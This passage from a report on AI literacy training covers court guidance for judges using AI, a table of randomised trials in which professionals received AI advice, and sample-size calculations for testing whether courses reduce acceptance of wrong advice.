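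Velasco and colleagues propose that training requirements should depend on a person's role. Everyone would learn the basics, people who use a particular system would learn how it fails, and those who oversee high-risk systems would also have to pass a documented assessment of their competence. The organisation would review the assessment at least once a year or whenever the system changed. They advise against certificates until there is a valid way to measure what people learn, because a certificate would make untested courses look rigorous.

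The weaker Article 4 has some merit. If nobody can measure AI literacy well, a duty to ensure a "sufficient level" of it is hard to enforce fairly, and organisations would probably have met it with attendance lists anyway. Professions also require much training that no one has tested in a randomised trial. But a course that only makes people more sceptical can do harm, and organisations can't detect that harm from attendance lists.

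### Guidance for judges

Guidance for judges mostly tells them to check what an AI produces. The judiciary of England and Wales first published such guidance in December 2023. It tells judges to check the accuracy of any information an AI tool gives them before relying on it, and reminds them that they are personally responsible for what they issue. In July 2025 the Administrative Office of the US Courts gave federal courts interim guidance that also recommends independently verifying AI output and cautions against delegating decisions to AI.

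UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for courts worldwide in December 2025. According to Odisha Plus (2025), judges should not, under these guidelines, delegate any part of their mandate to AI systems or "rely exclusively" on them to reach decisions. This rules out signing whatever the system produces, but it is less clear whether a judge may read the file, feel unsure and go along with the system's score.

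A judge can follow an instruction to verify when the AI cites a case, but she has no comparable check for a risk score.

Few courts seem to have done more than issue instructions. The earlier, 2024 draft of UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* reports a 2023 survey in which 44% of people working in justice systems already used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work. Only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training, so even fewer may have had access to training. UNESCO and the University of Oxford have since launched a free course on AI and the rule of law. It covers how judges should assess algorithmic outputs, according to SUFE's *UNESCO and University of Oxford launch a free global course on AI*, a university newsletter.

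### What the trials on professionals tested

The table lists the main randomised trials described so far in which working professionals had access to AI advice. It leaves out experiments that mainly compared experts with novices, because nobody can assign experience at random.

| Trial | Who took part | Was training randomised? | Right and wrong advice measured separately? | Real decisions? | Tested again later? |
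|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 for diagnosis | 50 American physicians | No, none given | No | No | No |
| GPT-4o for diagnosis | 60 doctors in Pakistan | No, all trained | No | No | No |
| Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice | 44 doctors in Pakistan | No, all trained | No | No | No |
| Traffic light beside ChatGPT's advice | 72 AI-trained doctors | No, all trained | No | No | No |
| GPT-4 with or without an introduction | 758 management consultants | Yes | Partly, on different tasks | No | No |
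| JudgeGPT | 1,559 judges in Pakistan | Yes, across two lotteries | No | Yes | Only their use of the tool |
| Risk scores in Dane County | 1,891 bail cases | No | Partly, as outcomes are missing for detained people | Yes | No |

Of the two trials that varied the training, the one on consultants found no benefit on the problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and the one on judges didn't measure whether trained judges caught more errors.

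The lung cancer experiment on Chinese medical students came closer to what is needed, because it varied the training and measured separately how often students accepted right and wrong advice. But the students were beginners, so the result may not apply to radiologists.

Reviews of the research add very little. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 medical studies and cite only one on the effect of an educational intervention. It measured trust in the AI, which teaching did not change. They also mention one study in which knowing about AI had no effect on clinicians' performance and another in which it was associated with worse performance. Only 13 of the 45 studies analysed right and wrong advice separately. Nobody has yet run the trials needed for a sound estimate of how much a course reduces professionals' acceptance of wrong advice.

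### How large a trial would have to be

More trials of the usual size wouldn't settle the matter individually. Suppose a course really does reduce acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 40%. That would be a worthwhile improvement if people went on accepting right advice. The number of decisions about wrong advice that a trial needs in each of two equal groups is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

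where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 50% and 40%, the answer is about 385 decisions per group.

The formula assumes that every decision is independent. In practice each participant makes several, and someone who falls for one error is more likely to fall for the next, so a second decision from the same person adds less information than a decision from someone new. If each person sees m pieces of wrong advice and the correlation between one person's decisions is ρ,

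$$\text{people per group} = \frac{n}{m}\,[\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,]$$

If each person receives three pieces of wrong advice and the correlation is assumed to be 0.3, the trial needs about 205 people per group, or 410 in total. It would need about 154 per group if the correlation were 0.1, and about 257 if it were 0.5.

Giving people more cases helps less than one might expect:

| Pieces of wrong advice per person | People needed per group |
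|---|---|
| 1 | 385 |
| 3 | 205 |
| 10 | 142 |
| 30 | 124 |

The number of people needed never falls below about 115, however many cases each one judges, because the trial has to average out the differences between people. Adding cases has another benefit, because a trial in which everyone sees the same three errors shows only whether the course helps with those three.

The trial with planted errors had 22 doctors in each group. Suppose a trial of that size compared trained with untrained doctors and showed each doctor three errors. It would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the fall from 50% to 40%, so the result would usually be "no significant effect" even though the course worked. When the effect was significant, the measured difference would be at least 21 points, more than twice the true effect. If researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones, small trials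 will make courses look either useless or far better than they are.

The trial on consultants was larger, but each consultant worked on only one problem. It had about 125 people per group and would have needed about 350 to reliably detect a difference between 70% and 60% correct.

A good trial also has to show that training doesn't make people reject more correct advice. Suppose each person judges 15 cases, 12 of them with correct advice, and untrained people accept 90% of that advice. With the same correlation of 0.3, a trial would need about 200 people per group to have 80% power to rule out a fall in acceptance of more than five percentage points. The 205 needed to test responses to wrong advice would be barely enough to test both.

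The JudgeGPT trial was nearly large enough. In it, 398 judges from the same lottery received the tool, 218 with the targeted course and 180 with the general one. If each had also evaluated three pieces of wrong advice, the trial would have had about a 78% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%. The extra task might have taken no more than an hour per judge.

### Why such trials are rare

Professionals are hard to recruit and their time is expensive. Giving 205 doctors the 20-hour course from the Pakistani trials would take 4,100 hours of their time before anyone tested them. The medical studies in Jackson and colleagues' review had a median of 86 participants, or 43 per group in a trial with two equal groups. That median leaves out the smallest studies, because the reviewers excluded 222 in the final round of selection for having too few participants, in most cases fewer than 30.

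Ordinary work also includes too few known AI errors. If an AI is right 95% of the time, each person would have to handle about 60 real cases to encounter three errors, and a group of 205 people would need about 12,300 cases. Someone would then have to establish the right answer in every case. A hospital might have to wait for biopsies, and a court could never do it for defendants the judge detained, because no one can observe what they would have done if released.

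Researchers can instead plant errors in old or invented cases, where the answer is known and nothing depends on the decision. They can't do this in live cases, because nobody could justify giving a judge a false risk score for a real defendant to see whether she noticed. In 12 of the 45 medical studies, researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its advice. Experiments with invented cases can't show whether people are more careful when a patient's health is at stake, or less careful when they have 40 other files to read.

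AI tools also change while researchers are studying them. The Lahore researchers used GPT-4o in their first trial and GPT-5.1 in the one with the traffic light. Only three of the 45 medical studies tested a language model, because the review's search ended in May 2025 and most of the studies covered older kinds of AI. A trial that recruits for a year, tests people again six months later and then waits for publication will report on a system that many hospitals have already replaced. Its result would still be useful if the course taught a way of checking any system, but much less useful if it taught the weaknesses of one.

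These obstacles make trials difficult, and the rules give people little reason to attempt them. A provider has no incentive to test a course that might fail, and its customers can comply without asking whether the course works.

A provider that already teaches large numbers of professionals could run a trial fairly cheaply. UNESCO and Oxford, for instance, could use a lottery to split the judges on their course into two waves, and have both waves judge the same set of old cases before the second wave takes the course. The course would cost no more than it does now. Smaller institutions could pool their results, provided that they tested similar courses and all reported how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. Nine or ten trials with 22 people per group would together have about as many participants as one large trial.
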